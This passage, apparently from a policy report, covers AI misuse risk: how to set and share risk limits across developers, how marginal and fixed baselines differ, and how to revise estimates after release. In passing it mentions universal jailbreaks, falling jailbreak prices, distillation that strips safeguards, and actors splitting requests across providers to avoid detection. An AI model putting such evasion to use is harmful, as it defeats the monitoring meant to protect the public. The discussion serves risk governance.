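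When models are substitutes, even expected harm depends on whether their weaknesses are linked. Suppose each of the 20 models has a 10% chance of having a weakness that gives the actors full access to its help, and otherwise gives them none. The actors need only one model with a weakness. If the weaknesses are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one model has one, so the expected uplift is 0.88 × 0.9, or 0.79 successes. If the models all have the weakness or all lack it, the expected uplift is only 0.09. Diversity makes it less likely that many deployments fail at once, but here it also gives attackers more chances to find a weakness. Expected harms still add, but the harm that comes through one model now depends on which others are available, so no developer can calculate its part alone.

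A cautious assessor can skip this calculation and assume that every actor finds a model that works, which gives 0.9. Actors may also combine several systems, so the total risk can exceed the risk estimated in any single assessment.

### Each model's share

If someone has to divide the 0.9 among the 20 models, the simplest way is equally, which gives each model 0.045. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, gives the same answer here. A model's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the total when the models arrive one at a time, taken over every possible order. Each model comes first in one-twentieth of the orders and adds 0.9 when it does. In the other orders it adds nothing, so its average is 0.9 / 20 = 0.045.

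Shapley values and equal division give different results when some models are more useful to attackers than others. Suppose 19 of the 20 models raise the success rate to only 0.5%, which adds 0.4 successes, while the strongest raises it to 1%, which adds 0.9. All 20 models can provide the first 0.4, so they share it equally at 0.02 each. Only the strongest can provide the remaining 0.5, so its Shapley value is 0.52, while each of the others has a value of 0.02. Equal division would still assign 0.045 to every model, which is too little for the strongest and too much for the rest.

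The shares depend on what counts as a separate model. In the original example, a developer that sold its model under two names would get two shares out of 21 instead of one out of 20, and every other developer's share would shrink, even though the risk would be the same. The assessor should therefore group products that give actors the same model before dividing the total.

A share also doesn't predict what would happen if a developer withdrew its model. With 20 equivalent models, each has a share of 0.045, but withdrawing one would prevent no successes because the actors would switch to another. In the unequal case, withdrawing the strongest model would prevent 0.5 successes a year, close to its share of 0.52, while withdrawing any other model would prevent none.

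## Setting a limit on the total and dividing it

Somebody has to choose the limit that determines whether a total is acceptable. Most AI developers now use capability thresholds, which describe model capabilities that call for extra safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares these with risk thresholds, which state how likely a given level of harm can be before the risk is too high.

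In principle, they prefer risk thresholds. A limit on harm can't guard against a harmless capability. It can use the same unit for cyber attacks and biological weapons, so a company can see where its safety spending would do most good. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Regulators can let companies choose the safeguards, and so avoid prescribing measures that soon go out of date.

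The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. One reason is that developers know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments know more about the attackers. Companies also have an incentive to estimate low when there is a limit, and the uncertainty makes that easy. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors judge separate steps of an attack, which would make the total harder to manipulate. Somebody also has to decide how to value a human life and how cautious to be, but companies already make those choices implicitly whenever they release a model.

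They therefore advise companies to set a risk threshold, work out which capabilities would push the risk above it, and base their decisions mainly on the resulting capability thresholds. In the original extortion example, a public release leads to 2,000 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed without the model, and each success costs $5 million. If the uplift may not exceed $100 million a year, then

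2,000 × (P − 0.02) × $5 million ≤ $100 million

so P can be at most 3%. The capability threshold for a public release is therefore any help that raises the success rate above 3%. Among the vetted businesses, who make only 20 attempts, even a 100% success rate would add just $98 million. The same risk threshold then gives no capability threshold at all.

The result is only as accurate as the estimate of N. If there were 20,000 attempts, P could be at most 2.1%, and a trial would need thousands of participants to distinguish 2.1% from 3%. Until estimates improve, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. For example, crossing a threshold might require a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests.

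### What the limit covers

A harm limit of $100 million a year means little unless it is clear whether it applies to each model, each developer or the whole industry. If it applies to each model, a developer can release ten models and cause ten times the harm without exceeding the limit. If it applies to each developer, the total permitted harm grows with the number of developers. A limit on the whole industry comes closest to what the public cares about, but no developer can tell from its own records whether the industry is meeting it.

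Koessler and colleagues point out that a limit should be stricter when it covers fewer kinds of accident, because they account for less of the total risk. US regulators of rocket launches used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The permitted total rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, but a launch with a risk of 50 in a million from debris and 10 in a million each from toxic gas and blast, which would have failed the old rule, now passes because its total is 70 in a million.

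The period a limit covers also matters. Aviation regulators set limits per flight hour, and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. For AI, Koessler and colleagues think twelve months might fit the business cycle, but a biological weapon could take several years to develop, so its harm would fall outside the period. Open weights raise a similar problem, because the developer can't withdraw them. A model that adds $50 million of harm a year for ten years stays within an annual limit of $100 million but adds $500 million in all. For open weights, an assessor should also estimate the harm over all the years people are likely to use the model.

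A limit on expected harm treats a million thefts of $1,000 the same as one disaster costing $1 billion. For deaths, regulators in other industries more often set a maximum frequency for each of several death tolls, which lets them be especially strict about large accidents. AI regulators would struggle to copy these numbers because they vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country.

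### How aviation reached one in a billion

Aviation regulators have turned a tolerable accident rate into a limit that engineers can apply to one part of an aircraft at a time. They started from the existing record. According to Sofema Aviation Services (2024), a training company, there was about one serious accident from operational and airframe-related causes per million flight hours, and roughly 10% of these accidents resulted from failures of the aircraft's systems. An older European advisory text, *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, says new designs should do no worse, which allows one serious accident from system failures per ten million flight hours.

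This target was hard to apply, because nobody could say whether an aircraft met it until engineers had analysed all its systems together. The regulators therefore assumed, "arbitrarily" in the text's own word, that an aircraft has about 100 potential failure conditions that would prevent it from continuing to fly and landing safely. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* gives the last step, which is to divide the target by 100. The whole calculation is

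(1 / 1,000,000) × 10% / 100 = 1 / 1,000,000,000 per flight hour

for each failure condition. Since expected numbers add up however closely failures are linked, 100 conditions at this limit can't exceed the target. But an aircraft with 300 such conditions could have three times the intended accident rate, even though every condition met its own limit.

Regulators don't rely on this number alone. The US rule on aircraft systems, section 25.1309, also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, so a manufacturer can't comply just by calculating that a dangerous failure is rare. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on the rule, replaced a version from 1988. It states that the guidance is voluntary and that manufacturers can show compliance in other ways. A single-failure requirement for AI would be that the failure of one safeguard can't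 be enough to cause a catastrophe.

An AI regulator would find two parts of the method hard to copy. Aviation started from a long accident record, which AI misuse lacks. Aviation's limit also applies to each flight hour, so the permitted number of accidents doubles if airlines fly twice as many hours. A limit for each AI model has the same weakness, because the total permitted risk grows with the number of models.

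### Dividing a limit among AI models

Suppose a government will accept $2 billion a year of expected harm from AI, and allots half of it to misuse. It expects ten models to be capable enough to matter, so it allots each one $100 million a year. If there are five kinds of attack, each model gets $20 million a year for each kind. If ten more such models are then released, these shares have to be halved to keep the total within the limit.

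| | 10 models | 20 models, same limit for each | 20 models, same total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit per model | $100 million | $100 million | $50 million |
| Limit per model for each kind of attack | $20 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| Total harm permitted | $1 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion |

The deployment in the earlier example has an upper bound of $90 million, so it passes while the limit is $100 million. If the government keeps the total at $1 billion, the deployment fails once the new models arrive, although nothing about it has changed. If the government instead keeps the $100 million limit for each model, the deployment still passes, but the total permitted harm doubles.

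The government could hold back part of the total from the start. If it gave the first ten models $50 million each, it would have $500 million left for the next ten. But early developers would face a stricter limit than the present risk requires. The government would also have to guess how many models are coming, since nobody controls how many AI models other companies release. An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, can count the failure conditions in its own design.

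Many industries use two limits instead of one. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable. Between the two limits, an operator has to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. In the UK nuclear industry, the limits on the risk of death for a member of the public are one in 10,000 and one in a million per plant-year. Under this approach, an AI developer just below its upper limit would still have to make cheap improvements, which would leave more of the total allowed risk for new developers.

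Dividing by the number of models also assumes that each one adds its own harm. This is true of failure conditions in an aircraft, but mostly not of equivalent AI models, like the 20 in the earlier example. If each of 20 perfect substitutes has an uplift of $1 billion when assessed alone, their total uplift is still $1 billion. Dividing a total limit of $1 billion into $50 million per model would therefore be safe, but twenty times stricter than necessary.

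Dividing the misuse budget among kinds of attack therefore makes more sense. With five kinds, each gets $200 million a year, however many models there are. The assessor compares that figure with the uplift actors get from all the models they can use, counting each actor once. This keeps the total fixed but doesn't determine which developer has to act when one kind of attack exceeds its share.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, apply risk budgets within a single AI system. They define risk as expected harm, attribute it to the system's datasets, hardware and models, and give each of these its own budget. Their monitoring program would repeatedly estimate how much of each budget the system is using, and change how the system runs when it exceeds one. It could respond to changes that an assessment before release would miss.

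However, separate budgets have the same drawback as the old rocket rule: a system could exceed one of them even though its total risk is acceptable. Banerjee and Raju also acknowledge that the sources of risk interact, and that a system's behaviour may not reveal which one is responsible. Their budget doesn't cover more than one developer. Extending it to the whole industry would require somebody with the power to intervene in every developer's systems, and even they could do nothing about copies of open models on private computers.

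### Limits in current rules

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) calls for risk acceptance criteria that include a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the margin has to allow for models that improve after the assessment, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and people who get around the safeguards. They find that companies often leave such margins out. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) also recommends building margins into thresholds, and setting "good, not perfect" thresholds rather than waiting for better data.

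If an assessor thinks that later improvements could raise the risk by half and that weaker safeguards could double it, she needs a threefold margin. With a limit of $100 million, her estimate could be at most about $33 million. But if she has already allowed for weaker safeguards in a bounding estimate, adding a margin for them would count the same uncertainty twice.

The Code also lets developers describe a risk in words, such as "moderate", instead of numbers. That may be more honest when the evidence is poor, but nobody can add up twenty "moderate" risks and compare the total with a limit.

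Ziosi and colleagues find that, even for a single model, developers mostly judge each risk separately and rarely say how they would judge them together. It is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a model, or whether a developer could make up for it by reducing another risk. Some other industries allow this kind of offsetting. Ziosi and colleagues list the criteria for accepting aggregate risk as an open problem, partly because nobody has a common unit for harms as different as fraud, deaths and discrimination.

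Anterola and colleagues summarise the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, as a risk of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They describe New York's RAISE Act in the same terms. The definition specifies how large the harm must be but sets no numerical limit on its probability, so it isn't a risk threshold in Koessler and colleagues' sense.

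An assessor also can't compare the law's figure directly with an annual total. In the cybercrime estimate by Anterola and colleagues, AI adds $19.2 billion a year in harm from phishing, but each successful attack costs only $10,000 on average. The total is nineteen times the law's figure, although no single crime comes close to it. Conversely, an attack that would cost $10 billion and has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year has an expected harm of only $10 million a year, even though it would be ten times as large as the law's definition requires.

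Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and use $1 billion a year only as a rough reference, so the exposure targets they derive from it, such as 1.5% of public access, don't show whether a developer complies with SB 53. To turn the legal definition into a risk threshold, a regulator would have to add a frequency, for instance by requiring that the chance of an incident this large stay below one in 1,000 per year across the industry.

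### The dispute over marginal risk

When the risk from a kind of attack exceeds its share of the budget, a developer may reply that its model adds almost nothing to what people can already get elsewhere. Judging models by this added risk, called marginal risk, avoids blaming one company for what others already offer and directs attention to decisions that would change the amount of harm.

A limit on marginal risk doesn't cap the total, because the baseline rises with every release. If each new model adds $40 million a year of harm to what was possible before, and the limit on marginal risk is $50 million, every model passes. After ten releases, the models together add $400 million a year, and after 25 they add $1 billion. Ziosi and colleagues cite critics who call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which the total grows without anyone noticing.

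European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to introduce no more risk than the current state of the art. Their baseline risk falls as transport gets safer, whereas the baseline risk for AI misuse can rise each time a more capable model appears.

It also matters whether the baseline includes models that competitors haven't released yet. Suppose two developers are each preparing an equivalent model that would add $90 million a year. If each assumes the other will release its model, both calculate a marginal risk of zero and go ahead. Koessler and colleagues warn that a developer could act recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to do so.

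Developers don't agree on a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found baselines that included human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models. The three largest developers' frameworks also differed when Anterola and colleagues compared them in July 2026.

| Developer | What it measures an increase against | How it treats other developers |
|---|---|---|
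| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | For biological and chemical weapons, the tools available in 2021 | Takes their behaviour into account through marginal risk |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | For cyber attacks, a world without generative AI | Says society is protected only if all relevant organisations take similar measures |
| Anthropic, version 3.2 (April 2026) | Looks for a "significant increase" in the likelihood of catastrophic harm, with no baseline in the quoted wording | Calls safety a collective action problem |

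OpenAI therefore uses a fixed baseline to decide whether a model crosses its lower threshold for biological weapons, but can still consider what competitors have done when it assesses the risk. A fixed baseline shows the total increase across successive models. In the example of models that each add $40 million, if every model can do whatever its predecessors could, the second adds $80 million compared with the fixed date and fails the $50 million limit.

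A fixed baseline can block models without preventing any harm. Once an open model adds $500 million a year in harm compared with 2021, every equally useful and accessible model that follows will be measured as adding the same $500 million and will fail the limit, even if its own marginal risk is zero. The baseline also gets harder to estimate over time, because an assessor has to work out what today's attackers could do with the tools of 2021, and data on attacks made without AI are becoming scarcer.

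She can use both baselines. She should compare the total uplift since a fixed date with the limit for the whole industry, and use marginal risk to judge what restricting a particular model would achieve. If the industry's limit is $300 million and each release adds $40 million, only seven releases fit within it. The eighth developer can fairly object that it adds no more than the others did, but because the total is fixed, either it has to wait or another developer has to reduce the risk it adds.

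If the total risk from models already available exceeds the limit, refusing new ones won't bring it down. If some of those models have open weights, the government would have to reduce the harm in other ways, such as improving defences.

### Who could hold a shared budget

Somebody has to decide which developer must reduce its risk to keep the total under the limit, and a developer can't fairly decide that for its competitors. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues note that in aviation the FAA, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

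No equivalent body exists for AI. According to Anterola and colleagues, SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own framework but not for failing to meet a standard shared by all developers. They think enforcement could develop through the EU's Code of Practice or a successor to SB 53.

Events in April 2026 showed how much still depends on each company's own rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in two of ten runs, and OpenAI classed the model as "High" under its framework and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten runs. Anthropic restricted access to the model, although the company had no cyber threshold that required this.

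A regulator managing a shared budget would need developers' data on capabilities and use, and the government's intelligence on attackers. It would also have to check the developers' estimates or make its own, because a shared budget gives developers a stronger incentive to report low figures. A developer that understates its risk by $50 million could use part of the budget that a more honest competitor needs.

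A national regulator would also have to decide what to do about foreign models. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit for AI may need to cover harm anywhere in the world, since developers offer their services globally. But a regulator in one country can't make a developer in another reduce its share. If the regulator wants to keep misuse harm to its own residents below $1 billion a year, and foreign open models already account for $600 million, it has $400 million left for the developers it regulates. Those developers would face stricter limits than their foreign competitors, and some attackers would switch to the foreign models.

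## Revising the estimate after release

A risk limit applies for as long as people use the model, but the assessor makes most of her assumptions before release, and any of them can stop being true. Jackson and colleagues report on a workshop whose participants wanted assessors to record every assumption, the evidence for it and how confident they are in it. Most agreed that assessors should update an estimate when the evidence changes, not only on fixed dates, for instance when a much more capable model comes out or someone documents a new kind of attack.

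### When a bounding population stops bounding

The $90 million bound for the vetted businesses assumed 30 accounts and one serious attempt a year from each. Each new account adds $3 million, so the 34th would push the bound above the $100 million limit. The assessor should reassess at the 31st, while she still has time to act. She should also track attempts per account, because if new software lets each customer make two attempts a year, the bound doubles to $180 million even with no new accounts.

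The triggers below are examples, and an assessor would set her own to match her assumptions.

| What changes | Observable sign | Trigger for reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| More users | Accounts with the relevant features, new resellers | The number of accounts exceeds the number assumed |
| New tools around the model | Software that lets the model carry out steps it could previously only describe | With the tool, the model completes a test task it used to fail |
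| A different release condition | A product opens to the public, or someone leaks or copies the model | Any route that the assessor had ruled out becomes available |
| Weaker safeguards | Red-teamers get past them faster, or the black-market price of a jailbreak falls | Testers need less time than the estimate assumed, or a novice could afford the jailbreak |
| New motives | A conflict begins, or criminals start discussing a new use | The first confirmed attempt by a kind of actor outside the assumed population |

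New tools can spread quickly from skilled actors to everyone else. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), anyone can now download software that reproduces much of the automation behind the espionage campaign of November 2025. An assessor who had assumed that only state-backed groups could automate their attacks would have to revise her choice of worst-case user population.

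A release condition can also change without the developer's consent. People can train a new model on the answers of an existing one, a technique called distillation. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that such a copy may keep the original's capabilities but not its safeguards. OpenAI says it acts each week against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts involved in copying campaigns. If someone published the weights of a good copy, actors would have something close to open access to the original, even though its weights had never left the developer's servers.

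### Plausibility, performance and observed use

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the evidence about misuse into three stages. At the plausibility stage, researchers find out whether a system can do a particular harmful thing at all. At the performance stage, they measure how well the system does it and whether it beats the other tools an actor could use. At the observed use stage, they look for people actually using the system to do it.

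Plausibility tests can correct the list of scenarios. A scenario should be added if a test succeeds even once, but it shouldn't be removed just because a test fails, since a better prompt or an extra tool might have produced a success. Goldstein and Sastry therefore suggest a safety margin, so that a system counts as capable if it comes close enough to success that later improvements could make up the difference.

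Performance tests can correct P and the baseline. In 2023, MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and policymakers took notice. The exercise showed that a chatbot could plausibly help with misuse, but it didn't measure uplift because it didn't compare the chatbot with a search engine.

Assessors can use observed use to correct N and the choice of actors, and may also find that they imagined the wrong misuse. In the 1980s, US officials worried that publishing encryption source code would help the Soviets break into American networks. The threat that emerged was from criminals, who used encryption to hide from the police. An assessor could make a similar mistake with AI by expecting terrorists to ask a model about chemistry when they mostly want help with planning and logistics.

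CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where Goldstein works, says that the framework covers how likely misuse is and leaves its severity to other research, so an assessor needs separate evidence for h.

### What developers see of misuse

OpenAI and Anthropic publish threat reports that give some evidence of how people misuse their models. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, and 6.5% used it to move around inside networks they had already entered.

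Anthropic's scoring system rated 33% of these actors as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the second. If about half of the 832 accounts came from each period, the rise is about seven times its standard error and is very unlikely to be due to chance. A change in what Anthropic detected is a more likely explanation, since the accounts include only those the company caught and knew enough about to analyse.

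The same accounts show why observed actors are getting harder to sort into skill tiers. The least skilled used about 16 different attack techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so an assessor who judged skill by the range of techniques could easily put a novice in an expert tier.

The case studies in Anthropic's September 2026 report are even less suitable for estimating N, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and says they aren't typical. Martin's *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (2026) notes that the report gives no broader figures on the scale of misuse. The cases are better evidence about capability. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that actors were using AI to speed up old methods, not gaining new offensive abilities. Eleven months later, Anthropic reported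 that individuals were sustaining campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. The companies see different users, so the two reports aren't a clean before-and-after comparison, but they are a good reason to revisit any estimate that gives lone attackers a low success rate.

### What developers miss

Some misuse goes unnoticed for a long time, so observed use can lead to an underestimate of the risk. According to Anthropic, one criminal group used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports on an Iranian campaign that OpenAI linked to nearly 100 articles, which real news outlets published under fake names between July 2025 and October 2026. Observed use can also lead to an overestimate. The operators of a separate Russian campaign asked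 ChatGPT to find incidents they could claim credit for, even if they had no part in them.

Leads from outsiders could help an assessor estimate how much misuse a developer misses. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), for example, says that the company's investigation of a Cambodian scam network began with a lead from WhatsApp. Suppose outsiders report 20 campaigns in a year, and the developer had already found 12 of them. That suggests the developer detects about 60% of campaigns, so if it found 90 in total, the true number would be about 150. With only 20 reports, the detection rate could be as low as 39%, which would mean about 230 campaigns. Even that could be too low if the campaigns outsiders miss are also the hardest for the developer to find.

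When a model's weights are open, the developer cannot see how anyone uses it. Goldstein and Sastry suggest that investigators and journalists look for traces of misuse, such as discussions on criminal forums and leaked chat logs. These can show that a kind of misuse exists, but they rarely show how common it is.

Activity spread across several providers is also hard to count. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes actors who use different AI models at different stages of their work. Each provider may then see only requests that look harmless. If several providers notice the same actor, adding up their figures counts that actor more than once. Participants in the workshop wanted an independent body, modelled on NASA's confidential system for reporting aviation safety problems, to pool such information.

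### Correcting a deployment within a month

The safety case by Clymer and colleagues includes a procedure for acting on new evidence. The developer releases the model only if its estimated risk is below the threshold. The red team keeps working after release, and at every point the developer needs a cautious forecast that the risk will still be below the threshold one month later. If the developer can't make that forecast, it has a month to improve the safeguards or, as a last resort, restrict access.

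For the forecast, Clymer and colleagues simulate the worst case. Novices begin attempts at different times, and then a universal jailbreak suddenly gives all of them the help they would get from an unprotected model. In their example, the risk takes three months to exceed the threshold, because an attempt takes time even with better help. If the developer needs one month to respond, it has two months to notice the problem.

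Clymer and colleagues admit that one month is arbitrary and would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't attract more attempts. If the risk rose steadily and in proportion to the number of attempts, tripling the attempts would bring it to the threshold in one month. The developer would then have to notice the jailbreak on the day it appeared.

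The procedure doesn't work for a release that the developer can't recall. In the earlier example of novices who make 20 attempts a year, the model adds 0.074 successes a year with safeguards and 0.366 without them. Suppose the safeguards on an API fail once in a year, and the developer takes a month to notice and another to fix them. The model then adds about 0.12 successes that year. If the developer had instead published the weights and users had removed the safeguards, the model would add 0.366 successes in the first year and about 3.7 over ten years.

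Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, so the assessor's forecast needs to cover the model's whole period of use. It also needs to assume that the safeguards don't work. New evidence can still help governments improve defences and help the developer decide whether to publish the next model. Offering the model through an API first would provide some evidence before the weights are released, though actors who want to avoid monitoring may wait for the weights.

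### How much a quiet period should count

If no attack follows a release, the assessor should lower her estimate, but often only slightly. Suppose she describes her uncertainty about the yearly rate of attacks, λ, with a Gamma(1, 1) distribution, which has a mean of one attack a year. Its density is proportional to e^(−λ). If attacks occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of none in t years is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two gives her new distribution, which is proportional to

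e^(−(1 + t)λ)

and has a mean of 1 / (1 + t). After three years without an attack, the mean has fallen from 1 to 0.25, or one attack every four years. There is still a 20% chance of at least one in the following year. For an attack that could kill thousands of people, that is a very large risk, and it would take 999 quiet years to bring the mean down to one in 1,000.

The result depends heavily on where she starts.

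| Prior distribution | Mean yearly rate before | Mean after three quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma(1, 1) | 1 | 0.25 |
| Gamma(1, 10) | 0.1 | 0.077 |
| Gamma(1, 100) | 0.01 | 0.0097 |

Three years without a detected attack can correct an estimate that was much too high, but they can't confirm one that was already low. They are also weaker evidence if some attacks go unnoticed. If the authorities would detect only half of all attacks, those three years provide only as much evidence as one and a half years with full detection, and the first mean falls only to 0.4.

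A jump in capability weakens the evidence further, because the quiet years reflect what people did with older models. If a new model makes attacks four times as frequent, the mean rises from 0.25 back to 1, its value before the three quiet years. If the assessor can't tell how much has changed, she can count each old year as a fraction of a year. If each counts as one-tenth, the three quiet years count as 0.3 years, and the mean is 0.77.

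The newest models have short usage records. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos models up to August 2026, but customers had only had access to the first of them since April. With a Gamma(1, 1) prior on the yearly rate of incidents, five months without one lower the mean from 1 to 0.71 a year. The first customers had also passed vetting, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what the public would do.

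### Why total losses are a weak check

An assessor may not be able to check her estimate for a common crime against actual losses. Anterola and colleagues expect AI to add $67.9 billion a year to cybercrime losses, about 14% of their $500 billion baseline. But the 90% interval for that baseline runs from $100 billion to $1,000 billion. With a baseline of $500 billion, total losses would be $568 billion if their estimate was right and $636 billion if AI added twice as much. Both totals are well inside the interval, so nobody could tell the two cases apart from the total alone.

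Comparing the same source from year to year works better, because errors that stay constant largely cancel out. If the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI for 2024 grew by 14%, the increase would be about $2.3 billion, which the FBI would notice. However, more victims might be reporting crimes, or crime might be growing for reasons unrelated to AI. Workshop participants also warned that damage estimates vary widely between sources, which makes it hard to test a risk model against past events. Year-to-year comparison isn't possible for a catastrophe that has never happened, because there are no past losses.

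Repeated measurements of the individual assumptions are more likely to reveal a change.

| Measurement | What it could reveal | What could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of accounts with the relevant features | A larger population | Resale and stolen accounts |
| Share of harmful requests in a random sample | More misuse | A new classifier that catches different requests |
| Time testers need to get a fixed set of requests answered | Weaker safeguards | Testers who improve with practice |
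| Share of test accounts posing as misusers that monitoring catches | Weaker detection | Testers who behave differently from real actors |
| Success rate in a repeated uplift trial | A higher P | Too few participants |

The samples have to be large enough to show a change in the rate of harmful requests. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, a random sample of a million should contain about ten harmful requests. If the rate doubles, the next sample should contain about 20. At the old rate, only about one sample in 300 would contain 20 or more. In a sample of 100,000, the same doubling would raise the expected number from one to two, but about a quarter of samples would contain two or more even at the old rate.

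The method also has to stay the same, which is difficult for a developer that keeps improving its safeguards. After studying the 832 banned accounts, Anthropic updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk actors. The share of banned accounts rated medium risk or higher could therefore rise again next year even if the actors don't change. To separate the two effects, Anthropic could run the old and new classifiers on the same sample of requests and compare the results.
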